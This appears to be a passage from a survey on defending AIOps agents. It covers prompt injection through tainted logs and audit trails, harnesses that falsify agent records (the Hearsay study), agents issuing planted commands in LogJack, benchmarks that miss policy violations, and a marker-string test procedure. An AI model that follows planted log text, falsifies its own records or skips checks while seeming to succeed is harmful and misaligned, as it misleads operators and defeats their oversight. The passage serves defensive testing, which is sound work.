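An audit trail is itself telemetry, and outsiders can put text in it because it includes any tainted log lines the agent read. Investigators therefore have to consider where its text came from. If an engineer asks another model to summarise the trail, the planted text may mislead that model too. Azarafrooz describes a less visible version, in which entries from separate sessions look harmless alone but form an injection when software joins them in one log. Storing outsiders' text separately, with only a pointer to it in the main record, reduces this risk. Shah and Kathrotia leave two problems open: an attacker can flood the trail with events or steer the agent to a route that nobody logs.

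The agent must not be able to change the trail either, which rules out a log file on a machine where it has a command line. Many systems add a hash chain, in which each record stores the hash of the one before:

*p*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous record and *p*ᵢ is the value stored in record *i*. If someone edits record 7, its hash no longer matches the value in record 8. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed those to the last record, because no later record holds its hash, until the researchers added a combined hash for every batch of 100 records. Someone who controls the whole log can still recompute every hash. To make such tampering detectable, the operator has to publish the combined hashes somewhere outside its control, such as a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. For internal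 audits, the researchers consider it sufficient to keep the hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

A hash chain proves that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it, but the record may have been false when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's harness so that it left the model's replies out of the record or invented sentences. The hash chain still passed its check in all 28 runs. An attacker who gets code into the agent's software could falsify the record in the same way. *Hearsay* also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* ranks protection against tampering as the least developed property of the tracing systems it surveys.

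Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, the better of two cautious models detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A third model detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% of the changes.

An independent second record worked much better. The researchers logged the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed, all from outside the harness, then used a program to compare the two records. They fixed the rules in advance and tested them on runs with a model they had not used before. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, not incidents. For an operations agent, the Kubernetes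 audit log could supply part of the second record, because the cluster writes it. The log would miss commands that reach containers without going through the Kubernetes API.

### Why a score on clean incidents says little about attacks

Operators usually choose an agent by its benchmark score, but most benchmarks contain no attacker. Nearly everything in their logs is true or at least not malicious, so an agent can believe any explanation it finds there without lowering its score. Under attack, the same habit makes it follow the planted diagnosis. In LogJack, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost flawlessly on the harmless cases but issued the planted command in more than half of the attack trials.

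Benchmarks also score repairs by whether the system recovers, so the lamp shop's downgrade would pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), an assessment framework for agents in cloud operations, similarly notes that agents can appear to perform well while violating policies or skipping checks.

### Measures for hostile conditions

Bilal and colleagues propose testing each agent on matched clean and hostile versions of the same tasks, with the permitted tools, the policy and the attacker's means of access stated in advance. They would report task and attack results separately, because a good diagnosis does not make up for a forbidden action. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), another survey, also lists unauthorised actions, rollback and human takeover among the results to report.

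For tool-call traces, Bilal and colleagues suggest a score that adds up the value of each step:

Score = Σᵢ (gainᵢ − λ · costᵢ − μ · violationᵢ)

Gain measures how far a query narrowed down the possible causes, violation is 1 if the step broke a policy and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the penalties. Violations would also be reported on their own, so that many useful queries can't hide one forbidden call, and attempted violations would be counted separately from executed ones.

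One measure of refusals is the share of cases with too little evidence in which an agent rightly stops, minus the share with enough evidence in which it wrongly stops. An agent that stops in 42 of 50 cases with too little evidence and in 6 of 50 with enough scores 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. If planted documents then made it stop in 30 of the 50 cases with enough evidence, its score would fall to 0.24. A separate measure, for jamming, is how often false refusals halt the work.

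A single rollback rate would mislead because good detection and bad proposals both raise it. In one worked example, 20 trial releases are harmful and 20 are healthy, and the system rolls back 18 of the harmful ones and two of the healthy ones. The overall rollback rate is 50%, but the useful figures are the share of harmful releases caught (90%), the share of healthy releases reversed (10%), the share of rollbacks that finished, and the time to recovery. Bilal and colleagues present these examples as templates and have not tested them on a working agent.

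The common benchmarks report little of this:

| Measure | AIOpsLab | SREGym | LogJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call traces | Time, steps, tokens and invalid calls | Scores the diagnosis and the final state, not the trace | Scores the first dangerous command |
| Gate violations | No | No | No; the software intercepts every command |
| Behaviour under hostile input | No | No, only random noise | Yes |
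| Refusals under jamming | No | No | No, though it counts warnings about injections |
| Completeness of rollback | No | No | No; nothing takes effect |

*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that reports accuracy, time, steps and tokens. According to Microsoft's web page on AIOpsLab, a central program validates and carries out each action, but it checks only whether the call is valid, not whether policy permits it. *AOI* (2026) counts 86 scenarios in the benchmark, only 13 of which require the agent to make a repair. Pasquini and colleagues had to add an attacker to the benchmark themselves.

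Clark and colleagues define an SREGym problem by its environment, the agent's tools, the faults and noise, and the checks on the answer. The tools include arbitrary Kubernetes commands, and no policy limits them. Shah built LogJack around hostile input, but LogJack does not score whether the agent found the real fault, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect result. Podala Narasimha says the most important next step is a Kubernetes benchmark that measures both usefulness and attack success as defences are added layer by layer.

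### A marker test in an isolated copy

An operator can test its own system without waiting for such a benchmark. It can use marker strings, as AIOpsShield's setup does to find the fields that outsiders can write to, and then trace them into the agent's context and proposals. The procedure below combines the measures of Bilal and colleagues with the methods of the experiments.

1. The team builds a copy of the application, the telemetry pipeline and the agent, with invented customer data and credentials that work nowhere else. It blocks outgoing connections except those to the model. Email and chat tools record their messages without sending them.
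2. It sends a different random string to every entry point: each form field, header and web address, and also tickets, chat messages, runbooks and connected tools. It does this once while the application is healthy and again during deliberate faults, because some records appear only when something breaks.
3. It searches the telemetry for the strings, including encoded and shortened versions.
4. It triggers an alert, lets the agent investigate, and searches a log of the requests to the model. Software outside the harness should write this log.
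5. It replaces the strings that reached the model with a harmless false diagnosis, which blames a setting that exists only in the copy and affects nothing. A random string can disappear when the agent paraphrases, whereas the invented setting remains recognisable in a proposal.
6. It repeats the runs with one defence switched off at a time. Otherwise a good filter would hide a faulty gate behind it.
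7. It lets some of the changes through, triggers a rollback, and checks the configuration, the data, the agent's memory and any unused approvals.

The team runs the same incidents without planted text for comparison, and counts:

| What to count | Out of | What a bad result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points whose marker appears in telemetry | All entry points tested | Fields that need filtering |
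| Runs in which planted text reaches the model | All hostile runs | Gaps in the filter |
| Proposals to change the invented setting | Runs in which the text reached the model | An agent that trusts outsiders' text |
| Such changes that take effect | Such proposals | Weak gates or careless approval |
| Correct diagnoses | Clean and hostile runs, separately | Distraction, or a filter that hides evidence |
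| Investigations that stop without a result | Clean and hostile runs, separately | Jamming |
| Complete rollbacks | Changes applied | Memory or approvals left behind |
| Runs that a colleague correctly identifies as attack or mistake | Runs shown, using only the audit trail | Missing fields in the record |

Counting each step of an attack separately shows where attacks stop. Suppose planted text reaches the model in 30 of 40 runs, the agent proposes the change in 12, and three changes take effect. The overall success rate is 3/40, or 7.5%, which is the product of the rates at the three steps (75% × 40% × 25%). The gates block nine of the 12 proposed changes, a larger share than is stopped at either earlier step, and relaxing them would raise the success rate to near 30%.

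Small tests can't rule out rare failures. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 runs to bring that limit down to 1%. Repeating one attack text adds little, so the team should vary the wording and have someone who knows the defences write some of the attacks. The team also has to repeat the test after each change of model, instructions or log format.
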